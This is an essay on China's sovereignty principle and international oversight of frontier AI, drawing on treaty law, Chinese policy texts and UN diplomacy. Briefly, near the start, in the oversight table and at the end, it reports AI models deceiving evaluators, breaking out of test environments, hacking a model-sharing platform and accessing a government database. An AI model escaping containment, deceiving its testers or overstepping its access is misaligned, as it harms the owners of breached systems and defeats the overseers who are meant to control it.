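# China's sovereignty principle and international oversight of frontier AI

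## What do sovereignty and oversight mean when the subject is frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. The Chinese government tells other governments that every state may choose its own AI technology and rules for it, and also calls for a global framework to govern AI. Whether these positions are compatible depends on what the framework would do. Sending inspectors into data centres or counting the chips inside them would require a good deal more of states than publishing principles and training officials, which would require little.

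Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its legal equality with other states. Oversight, as used here, covers any arrangement by which outsiders review a state's or a company's AI development, from voluntary reports to enforcement. Verification is narrower and means checking, by agreed methods, that a party is keeping a commitment it has already made.

### Why check the training of AI models at all?

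Most product regulation starts when a product goes on sale. Proposals for frontier AI often start earlier, at training, when a developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of chips to produce the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. One reason is that the weights exist before release, and anyone who steals them has the model. Another is that frontier training takes a lot of computing power (compute), which outsiders can measure.

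One reason for checking is misuse. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* that China's Commerce Ministry had defended a draft list of export controls by citing non-state actors who might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The ministry's spokesperson also wanted AI to remain under human control, which concerns a different risk, that a model might act against its developers' intentions and they could not stop it. On this second risk, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed for The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, pointed to a framework from a Chinese standards committee that lists models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments.

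Rivals also mistrust each other. A country that slows down or adds safeguards gives something up, and it gains little if the other side only pretends to do the same. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification can let countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them.

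Fear of losing control of AI can also lead people to favour a stronger state rather than outside checks. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (an article on "sovereign AI" in the Global South), Zhang and Chen (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that AI changes faster than legislators can write rules and that even a model's designers cannot fully predict what it will do. They borrow from the German jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that the sovereign is whoever decides in an emergency, and conclude that governments must take back the deciding role from technology companies. They also distinguish "AI sovereignty", a legal claim to supreme authority over AI systems and data flows on a state's territory, from "sovereign AI", the practical policy of building the capacity to exercise that authority. They expect data, chips and talent to keep crossing borders, and they want states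 to help write international rules rather than isolate themselves. But someone persuaded by their argument will probably look to a national regulator before a foreign inspector.

According to Zhao, Chinese officials can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed giving an independent outside evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while a model is in development. Chinese rules do not provide for this. Since Chinese regulation already includes the inspection of AI training, the harder question is who besides Chinese officials may carry it out.

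### Sovereign equality and domestic jurisdiction

China's account of sovereignty and oversight starts from the United Nations Charter of 1945. In a June 2026 white paper, the Chinese government urged all countries to uphold an international order centred on the UN and based on the Charter's principles. Two provisions in Chapter I of the Charter matter most here. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. This equality is legal and does not depend on power or wealth, so Tuvalu and China each have one vote in the General Assembly. Article 2(7) denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

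Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under that chapter, the Security Council may determine that something threatens international peace and order measures against it, from cutting trade and communications to military force. Article 25 commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. In theory, the Council could find that an AI project threatened the peace and demand access to it, even if the host government objected.

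In practice, the Security Council could not compel China, because decisions of this kind need the concurring votes of all five permanent members, and China is one of them. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so China could veto a measure aimed at its own laboratories. The United States could do the same. The UN therefore cannot use its strongest power of compulsion against the two countries where most frontier AI development takes place.

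What counts as a domestic matter also depends on a state's international obligations. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state's domestic policy falls within its exclusive jurisdiction provided that it breaks no international obligation. AI training is a domestic matter today because no treaty covers it. If a state signed one, the subjects it covered would no longer be that state's business alone.

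### The Five Principles and cyber sovereignty

China has its own formula for sovereignty, the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which appeared in the preamble to a 1954 agreement between China and India on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Much of this restates the UN Charter, but as a bargain between governments in which each side shows restraint in return for the other's.

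The principle of non-interference bears most directly on oversight, and its reach depends on what counts as interference. The judges in the Nicaragua case defined the legal rule, which lawyers call non-intervention, fairly narrowly. An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence a choice that a state may make freely, such as the choice of its political or economic system. Under that test, criticising another country's AI laboratories and asking to inspect them are both lawful. Chinese official language is often broader. In its paper on cyberspace, the Chinese government says that states may choose their path of development "free from any external interference", without limiting this to coercion.

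That paper, the Chinese government's *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, is the clearest official statement of cyber sovereignty, which extends a state's sovereignty to the networks, data and online content within its borders. It dates from December 2021, according to *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, an entry in a legal reference work run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. China Daily's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) has almost the same definition. The reasoning behind the doctrine is partly historical. A Chinese text on the Wuhan University website describes sovereignty as following human activity, from land in the agricultural age to sea, sky and outer space in the industrial age, and now to networks.

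The government's paper sets out four rights:

- independence, meaning the choice of one's own path and policies;
- equality in making international rules;
- jurisdiction, which covers legislation, administration and the courts;
- defence against infringement from outside.

It then divides cyberspace into physical, logical, application and social layers and claims state authority over each. A frontier AI laboratory falls under at least two of them. Its data centre is physical infrastructure, and its models belong to the application layer, where states have jurisdiction over the development and operation of software.

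The paper also lists duties, including a duty not to access another state's information infrastructure "without permission". Hacking into a Chinese data centre to see what is running there would plainly break this rule, and Beijing would consider it a wrongful act under international law. A visit by inspectors whom the government had invited would not break it, because they would have permission.

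Other governments have never fully accepted the doctrine. After China presented its position to a UN working group, a group of 27 countries called for a "free, open" cyberspace, as Simone McCarthy reported for the South China Morning Post. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that China's approach to AI governance reflects a wish to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties, and traces it to the country's long effort to censor foreign content online. If he is right, Beijing might object less to a scheme that counted chips than to one that examined what models may say about politics, though this is an inference and chips raise security concerns of their own. China has continued to expand the doctrine. In July 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs added a principle of "digital sovereignty", which covers AI, in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber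 Governance* (2026).

### Consent and the case of the Wimbledon

A state that agrees by treaty to admit inspectors does not give up its sovereignty, if the reasoning in the S.S. Wimbledon case extends to inspections. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Germany had been wrong to refuse the ship passage through the Kiel Canal, because the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open. The court held that a treaty obligation restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that the right to enter into such agreements is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

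On 21 March 1921 the steamship *Wimbledon* arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The director of canal traffic turned it away because Germany was neutral in the war between Russia and Poland, and its neutrality orders forbade the passage of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* waited eleven days, then took the longer route round Denmark. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought a claim against Germany.

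The case went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, as the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). Germany argued, much as states do in AI diplomacy, that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have signed them away in advance. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that making one does not abandon sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), in the yearbook of its International Law Commission, repeats the sentence as a general rule and adds an exception for protected states, which usually cannot make their own treaties because another state concludes treaties for them. On this view, a state that could not agree to inspection would be less sovereign than one that could.

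The Nicaragua judgment applies the same reasoning to domestic politics and arms. The judges found that a state may bind itself even on how it holds elections, since it is "sovereign for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty". They also found that no rules limit a state's armaments except those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If that holds for weapons, it is hard to see how general international law could cap a training run in a country that had not agreed to a cap.

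The two judgments also bear on the terms of a state's consent. In the *Wimbledon* case, the judges were ready to read a limit on sovereignty narrowly where its wording was in doubt, but not against its plain meaning. Inspectors could therefore rely much more on an express right of entry than on a vague duty to "cooperate on safety". It also matters to whom a state makes its promise. When the United States argued that Nicaragua had broken pledges to the Organization of American States, the judges replied that even if those pledges had been legally binding, only the organisation could have monitored them. By that reasoning, a Chinese commitment to a UN body would not entitle the United States to monitor China's compliance.

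The argument is weakest when a state consents under pressure. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, and Chinese governments have long condemned the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on the Qing dynasty. Modern treaty law voids agreements obtained by the threat or use of force. The law is less clear on economic pressure. The judges in the Nicaragua case held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it. A government that withheld chips until China accepted inspections might therefore be acting lawfully, though Beijing might still call it coercion.

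Sovereignty is therefore an obstacle to international oversight only when others impose it without the government's consent. Whether to accept oversight is a political choice, which China's leaders will make on grounds of security, advantage and trust.

### Six steps of oversight

How hard that choice is depends on the kind of oversight proposed. The table lists six steps, roughly from least to most demanding. The examples are hypothetical.

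| Step | What outsiders obtain | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Whatever the developer or state decides to disclose | A company publishes the results of its safety tests before it releases a model |
| Incident notification | Prompt word that something has gone wrong | One government alerts another that an AI agent has escaped its test environment and is attacking outside computers |
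| Shared model testing | Direct evidence of how a model behaves | Testers from two countries try the same model to see whether it will help design a pathogen |
| Compute monitoring | A picture of where AI chips are and what large-scale work they do | A data centre reports every training run above an agreed size to an international body |
| On-site inspection | A look at the facility itself | Inspectors visit a data centre and compare the chips in the racks with the number declared |
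| Enforcement | The power to impose a cost for a breach | Members of a treaty body vote to cut off chip sales to a state that exceeded an agreed limit |

With reporting and notification, outsiders mostly have to take the other side's word. Diplomacy has so far reached the notification stage. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that the United States had proposed to China a notification mechanism for certain AI-related national security incidents. From shared testing onwards, outsiders gather their own evidence, and the host's secrets are at greater risk. The order is only approximate, because a test that required access to the model weights could expose more than a visit to a data centre, and Amodei's resident evaluator would combine testing with a permanent presence on site.

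States monitor one another's large facilities without consent, using satellites and other remote intelligence that arms-control negotiators call national technical means. But a satellite image of a data centre reveals little about the model being trained inside. On-site inspections require the host government's consent, and it can attach conditions. Under managed access rules, for example, the host may cover equipment or documents unrelated to the commitment under review.

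Enforcement can also rest on consent, if a state joins a body whose founding treaty already contains the penalties. The state may dislike a penalty, but it agreed to the procedure. Unilateral sanctions against a state that never accepted the rule being enforced lack that consent.

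## What do China's official AI texts say about each state's right to set its own rules?

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China set out its position on governing AI in six official texts and a UN General Assembly resolution it sponsored. None of them is a treaty. Most of the proposals in the six texts use the word "should", and a government could ignore them without breaking international law. But Chinese diplomats would bring these texts to any negotiation on oversight and would find it awkward to retreat from them.

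Most of the texts mention respect for sovereignty, but they usually only imply that each country has the right to write its own AI rules. When Chinese officials spell out a right to choose, they mostly mean a choice of technologies, products and paths of development.

### Suppliers and the buyer's law

Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in Chinese and English. Under its sovereignty clause, which is about trade, anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". In the Chinese version, the supplier should also accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, but the English version omits this.

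The clause places a duty on the seller that benefits the buyer's government. An American company with users in China would have to follow Chinese rules on content, and a Chinese company with users in Brazil would have to follow Brazilian law, including any requirement for audits or test results. The clause therefore supports outside review of Chinese AI, but only by the governments of countries where the product is sold. It is of little use to a government worried about a model still being trained in another country.

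In the same clause, the ministry opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. Its concern here is how a foreign model might affect a society and its politics. In a later clause, it says all countries, whatever their size or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese diplomats usually use the latter phrase for American restrictions on chip exports. In the Chinese version, the ministry objects only to "malicious" (*eyi*) obstruction, a word the English version omits. Few governments would call their own restrictions malicious, so the qualifier may help Beijing defend the AI export controls it has since drafted.

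The Initiative comes closest to recognising a state's right to set its own rules when it calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". The phrase is in a sentence about how governments should reach international consensus, so it treats the differences as a starting point for negotiation rather than a reason to avoid it. Zhang and Chen, the Fudan University scholars who wrote on "sovereign AI", quote a stronger passage from the Initiative, which demands respect for the AI development path and governance model that each country has chosen. That passage is not in the Chinese text that the ministry published, nor is a second phrase they quote, on territorial integrity and development interests.

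### An equal right to develop AI

In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations and bind no member, but other governments have since cited this one as a source of rights. In September 2025, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional grouping whose largest powers are China and Russia, declared in Tianjin that, in line with the resolution, "all countries enjoy the equal right to develop and use AI". In the translation that Geopolitechs published as *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the wording is almost the same as in China's own Initiative.

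An equal right to develop AI protects a state against exclusion. A government could invoke it against an export ban, or against a licensing scheme that reserved frontier training for countries already ahead in AI. The government would have a weaker case against a check that applied equally to every developer.

In Tianjin, the leaders issued a separate declaration on AI, in which they agreed to develop a mechanism for dialogue "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". They supported a central role for the UN in decisions about AI, but only after full consideration of members' priorities and domestic laws. The plans for joint AI applications and investment are voluntary.

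China released its thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The preamble lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, alongside safety and controllability, without ranking them. Point 11 calls for global digital governance based on compliance with international law and respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". A treaty that allowed inspections would be part of international law, so China could admit inspectors under such a treaty and still comply with point 11.

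### Sovereignty in the texts of 2026

The strongest language is in the June 2026 white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, in which China's State Council Information Office called sovereign equality "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations". The explanation that follows is mostly about the right of every country, large or small, to take part in global governance and benefit from it. The white paper also names sovereignty among the principles for writing law in new domains such as the deep seas, outer space and cyberspace, and urges governments to move ahead with that work. The same paragraph includes a sentence on AI, about guarding "the red line of security and ethics". The Chinese government evidently expects sovereignty to shape new international rules and does not treat it as a reason to have none.

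The duties in the white paper fall mainly on "major countries", which should not impose their own rules on others. The government complains of "long-arm jurisdiction", the practice of applying one state's law to conduct in another. Together with the Initiative, this amounts to a territorial rule. A supplier must follow the law of the country where it does business, and that law does not apply beyond the country's border. An American law requiring a Shanghai laboratory to hand over records because it had trained a model on American chips would break this rule.

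Xi did not use the word sovereignty when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He wanted AI to leave the world's cultures and civilisations intact. He also wanted a global governance framework, backed by broad consensus, "at an early date". His most specific announcements were about aid, including 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

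The conference also produced a fifteen-point Chair's Statement. By diplomatic custom, such a statement is the chair's own account and does not commit the participants. The timing supports this reading, because MLex, a regulatory news service, carried the statement in *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) on 17 July, the first day of the four-day event, so the organisers must have drafted it before most of the discussion. The full text is in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In point 15, the chair asks everyone to "respect the differences in histories, cultures, social systems and forms of civilization". The word "sovereignty" appears only in a closing passage about the principles of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

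Yao (2026), a Fudan researcher, singled out point 15 in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua. He argued that effective global governance does not require every country to copy the same model, and that countries should look for common ground through continual coordination. In his view, states keep different domestic systems and still negotiate rules between them.

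Days later, Chinese diplomats at the UN in New York made the right to choose explicit. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty". It said that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development and to "independently choose AI technologies, products, and services", and that nobody should force a country to take sides. This mostly protects buyers, such as a government that wants to run a Chinese model on American chips without being punished by Beijing or Washington. The ministry frames its position on rules as a prohibition: "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others".

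China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, came closer to affirming each state's right to set its own rules in July 2026, when it issued an initiative on governing AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Johanna Costigan reported in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that the initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". She doubted that Beijing would practise this respect. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China and has no sovereignty to respect, so its principle protects only those it recognises as states.

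### Clauses that point towards oversight

The same texts contain requests that would be hard to meet without some kind of review. The table matches the most relevant requests to the six steps of oversight, from voluntary reporting to enforcement. The third column gives the most demanding step the wording could support, which may be more than the drafters intended.

| Text | Clause closest to oversight | Step it could support | Who would do the checking |
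|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Testing and assessment by risk level; AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Shared model testing | Unstated |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Sharing of information on safety risks; platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments | Incident notification, and a limited form of shared testing | Probably each country's own assessors |
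| Xi's Shanghai speech (2026) | Technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Incident notification, if governments passed warnings on | Unstated |
| Chair's Statement (2026) | Guardrails for frontier models; emergency response "on a global scale" to terrorist and criminal misuse | Incident notification | Companies and governments |
| Position paper on cyber governance (2026) | Global standards and a system for testing the risk levels of large models | Shared model testing | Unstated |

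The General Assembly resolution and the white paper are harder to classify. Capacity-building is a form of help and doesn't involve review. A "red line of security and ethics" is a principle, and the sentence containing it gives no procedure for determining whether a developer has crossed the line.

None of the five texts in the table mentions inspection or the verification of commitments. Only two mention computing power. The Action Plan calls for more of it, with a unified system of technical standards. The Chair's Statement discusses placing large computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy, and monitoring the energy use and environmental impact of AI. Electricity use is a rough indicator of how much work a data centre is doing, so environmental monitoring might also reveal something about training, though the statement doesn't make this connection.

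A simpler reason why verification is missing is that the five texts contain almost nothing to verify. They set no limit on the size of a training run and name no capability that developers must never build. The Initiative, Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement call for AI to always remain under human control, while the Action Plan uses the looser term "controllability". An inspector could check neither without an agreed definition, and "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noted in DigiChina's forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In Xi's speech, she was struck by the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*), which she thought probably meant AI systems going wrong. She knew of no earlier time he had used it about AI specifically. Even so, she was not sure that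 China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worry that a powerful model might pursue its own aims.

The Initiative asks "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that develop AI, for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". Out of context, that phrase could be mistaken for a description of verification. For "monitored", the Chinese version uses *jiandu*, which usually means supervision. A developer that met the request would have a system that could be supervised, but the ministry did not say by whom. The wording allows for either a Chinese regulator or an international one.

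The proposal in the position paper for a global system to test large models leaves the same gap, and three quite different arrangements would fit it:

- an international laboratory that receives models from every country and tests them itself;
- national laboratories that run the same tests and exchange results;
- companies that grade their own models on a common scale.

The Action Plan favours something like national laboratories with mutual recognition, a common arrangement in trade in which one country accepts another's certificate without repeating the test. Outsiders would see the test result for a Chinese model but might not be able to examine the model itself. They would have to trust Chinese assessors to be honest and competent, and China would have to trust American assessors in the same way. This is a weak check between two governments that mistrust each other, though each could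 strengthen it by letting the other's experts watch the tests. The idea appears in a point about helping developing countries, so the drafters may not have had the United States in mind.

Most of the monitoring Xi mentioned in his speech is likely to happen inside China. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that China still concentrates on applications of general-purpose models and imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. If domestic testing becomes stricter, Chinese assessors would at least have results to share.

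### "Sovereign AI" in Chinese scholarship

Official texts rarely define sovereignty, so Chinese academic work helps show what the idea contains. The phrase "sovereign AI" became widely known in February 2024, when Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, urged governments at a summit in Dubai to produce AI with their own infrastructure, data and workforce. Zhang and Chen consider his appeal largely a way to sell chips, but they argue that governments also want security. They base their account on two sides of sovereignty: the state's supremacy at home, which leads it to plan and regulate the industry, and its independence abroad, which leads it to try to rely less on foreign technology and gain a voice in international rules.

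Zhang and Chen call the goal of independence "open strategic autonomy", in which a state seeks control over the technology it uses without having to be self-sufficient or own all of it.

Indonesia is one of the two case studies, along with Brazil. Under its 2022 data protection law, companies may send personal data abroad, but they need the regulator's approval to process it offshore, so that officials can supervise the work and have access for audits. In June 2025 the payments company GoTo Financial moved its systems to a Jakarta data centre owned by the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, and all the data stayed in the country. This is an example of the Initiative's supplier clause in practice, with a Chinese company providing the service under Indonesian law. Indonesia's sovereignty in this example rests partly on the state's power to audit companies.

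Zhang and Chen also argue that China's open models, which anyone may download and adapt, support other countries' sovereignty. They say open code lets a government examine a model's logic and make sure that its answers fit local values and rules. This is too optimistic because, as they accept earlier in the article, even a model's designers cannot fully explain its behaviour. A government with a copy of the weights can still test what the model does, as often as it likes and without asking Beijing. Such testing is very useful for oversight, but it happens after release, so it cannot replace a check during training.

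They object to who writes international rules. According to a figure they cite, employees of companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM held over 60 per cent of the key posts in the working group for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They contrast China with the European Union, whose rules spread abroad because foreign companies want access to its market, and say that China does not require others to accept its methods or standards. A scholar who holds these views could accept common rules for frontier AI, but would examine closely who had drafted them.

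### A shield against foreign power, or a bar to review?

Sovereignty in Chinese AI policy can be read as a defense against foreign companies and export controls, and the wording supports this reading well. Most of the sovereignty clauses accompany complaints about suppliers that disregard local law, governments that cut off chip supplies, or powers that force others to take sides or impose rules unilaterally. None of the five texts in the table includes a complaint about review by an international body that China had helped to design.

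The alternative reading is that sovereignty bars all outside review. Its defenders would first cite the white paper's "supreme norm" and the principle of non-interference, which the position paper applies to cyberspace without defining interference. They could add that the principle of respect for different social systems has no stated limit. A Chinese official could use that principle to reject an international test of a model's political answers, and perhaps of its "values" more broadly. It would be a much weaker argument against testing whether the model helps people make a pathogen, since China itself wants governments to prevent terrorists from misusing AI.

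A complete bar is also difficult to reconcile with the ministry's proposal for a global system of testing. The two are compatible only if governments agree on the tests and each state runs them on its own models. Both that arrangement and joint testing by invitation would satisfy every clause quoted here, so it is impossible to tell from the wording alone how far Beijing would go.

The texts are more informative about particular oversight schemes. If Malaysia wanted to test a Chinese model before its ministries used it, the Initiative would oblige the Chinese supplier to cooperate if Malaysian law required it. If the United States offered chips only to Chinese data centres that admitted American auditors, China could cite its objections to coercive measures and to one country imposing rules on others. The position paper's complaint about "small-circle governance" would apply to an inspection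 group formed by the United States and its allies. The ministry also insists that private companies must not take over the work of states, and that objection would apply to a scheme that the leading laboratories ran among themselves.

The remaining option is an agreement, under the UN or directly between governments, that gives American and Chinese laboratories the same duties. The clauses quoted here neither prevent China from signing one nor commit it to do so. The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus and a gradual approach, so Beijing would expect a say over every term, including who the inspectors were and what they could see.

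## What has China said at the United Nations about an international body to supervise AI?

Chinese diplomats have asked for international rules on AI since 2022, and since October 2023 their government has supported discussing an international institution to govern it. They want the United Nations at the centre of this work, which they mostly describe as coordination. In published accounts of their speeches up to November 2026, they neither propose nor rule out having a UN body inspect a country's AI laboratories or check a government's claims about them.

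### From an ethics paper to a UN institution

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to the UN. Most of it concerned what governments should do at home. China also called for an international agreement on AI ethics and a widely accepted governance framework, while respecting how each country already governs AI. It did not propose an organisation to run the framework.

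At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's then ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented five principles for governing AI (China Daily, 2023). He said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and supported a central coordinating role for the UN in establishing guiding principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*.

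Zhang came closer to discussing supervision in a passage quoted in a forum post, *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*. He wanted stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire lifecycle of AI", so that humanity could "press the pause button at critical moments". A model's life cycle includes its training, so this would cover frontier AI before release. In the quoted passage, Zhang does not say whether the company, its government or an international body would press the button. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, was more specific at the same meeting. He said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate "an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor its use".

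Three months later, China devoted a clause of its Global AI Governance Initiative to the UN's role. The clause supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI and coordinate on major questions of AI development, security and governance.

This is the strongest official Chinese support for a new UN body, but it commits Beijing to very little. Governments could hold discussions for years without founding anything, and an institution that only coordinates would not need access to data centres. The Chinese wording is also loose, using *zhili*, the general word for governance, which covers everything from conferences to courts. The drafters did not use *jianguan*, the narrower word for regulation and supervision, for the institution.

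### The nuclear agency and two milder models

At the July 2023 meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

These bodies have different powers. The nuclear agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the host states, and its board can report a breach to the Security Council. The aviation organisation sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but leaves regulation of the airlines to national authorities. The climate panel reviews published research and has no power to inspect. China could therefore welcome Guterres's general idea without accepting inspections.

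The nuclear model would also need major changes to fit AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, but does not require this of the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China. An AI treaty with the same rules would exempt the two countries that build most frontier models and require inspections in all others. Beijing might like that arrangement, but would struggle to defend it to the developing countries whose equal rights it champions.

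In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI considered whether to recommend an international agency and decided against it for the time being. Its members added that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the Security Council in July 2023, was a member, but he served in a personal capacity, so his membership does not show that the Chinese government agreed.

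Guterres still draws on the nuclear example. In September 2025 he told the Council that the world had met earlier dangers, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing to rules and building institutions (UN News, 2025). Chinese diplomats, at that meeting and afterwards, agreed in general terms that AI needs global governance, but the published accounts of their speeches do not mention the nuclear agency.

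### The panel and the Dialogue

Between 2023 and 2025, the Chinese mission spoke more about who would write the rules than about how anyone would check compliance. In December 2024 Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, told the Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. He also opposed imposing rules on others, according to China Daily (2024). In May 2025, at an event on capacity-building organised by China and Zambia, he promised that China would "support the central role of the UN", China Daily reported. The audience was largely developing countries seeking access to AI.

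The General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 with Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. Its subjects include safe AI development, the needs of developing countries and the "interoperability" of national rules, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Interoperability means that different national systems can work together, which implies that each country keeps its own.

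Neither body can supervise anyone. The panel has no right to demand a company's records, and the General Assembly could not have given it the right to enter premises by passing a resolution.

China supported both bodies. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called them "important platforms for enhanced communication, consensus building, and expanded cooperation" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu*, Foreign Ministry text). The phrase describes the resolution accurately. The day before, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma had told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI and presented Xi's Initiative as the way forward.

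Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States at that Council meeting. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Neither of the new bodies could control anything, so he was objecting to what they might lead to.

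The scholar Li Yan sees the UN's role in much the same way as Ma. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security. In the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li lists the UN's core functions in AI as "value guidance, agenda-setting, rule coordination, and multi-party facilitation", but not supervision. Li does expect the panel and the Dialogue to take the UN beyond ethical appeals into "risk monitoring", though for a panel of scientists this means following the evidence rather than monitoring laboratories.

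The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. On 31 July, Fu said that China would consult and cooperate with other countries through the UN on major questions about AI governance (China Daily, 2026). The global testing system in the July position paper on cyber governance is the closest thing to supervision that Chinese diplomats have proposed at the UN.

### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

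By September 2026 AI had become a main subject at the UN. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022. It also describes some of the events behind the increase. As the Assembly opened, the new scientific panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

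France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, called a meeting of ministers for the same day. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. French diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. But China or the United States could veto any binding measure.

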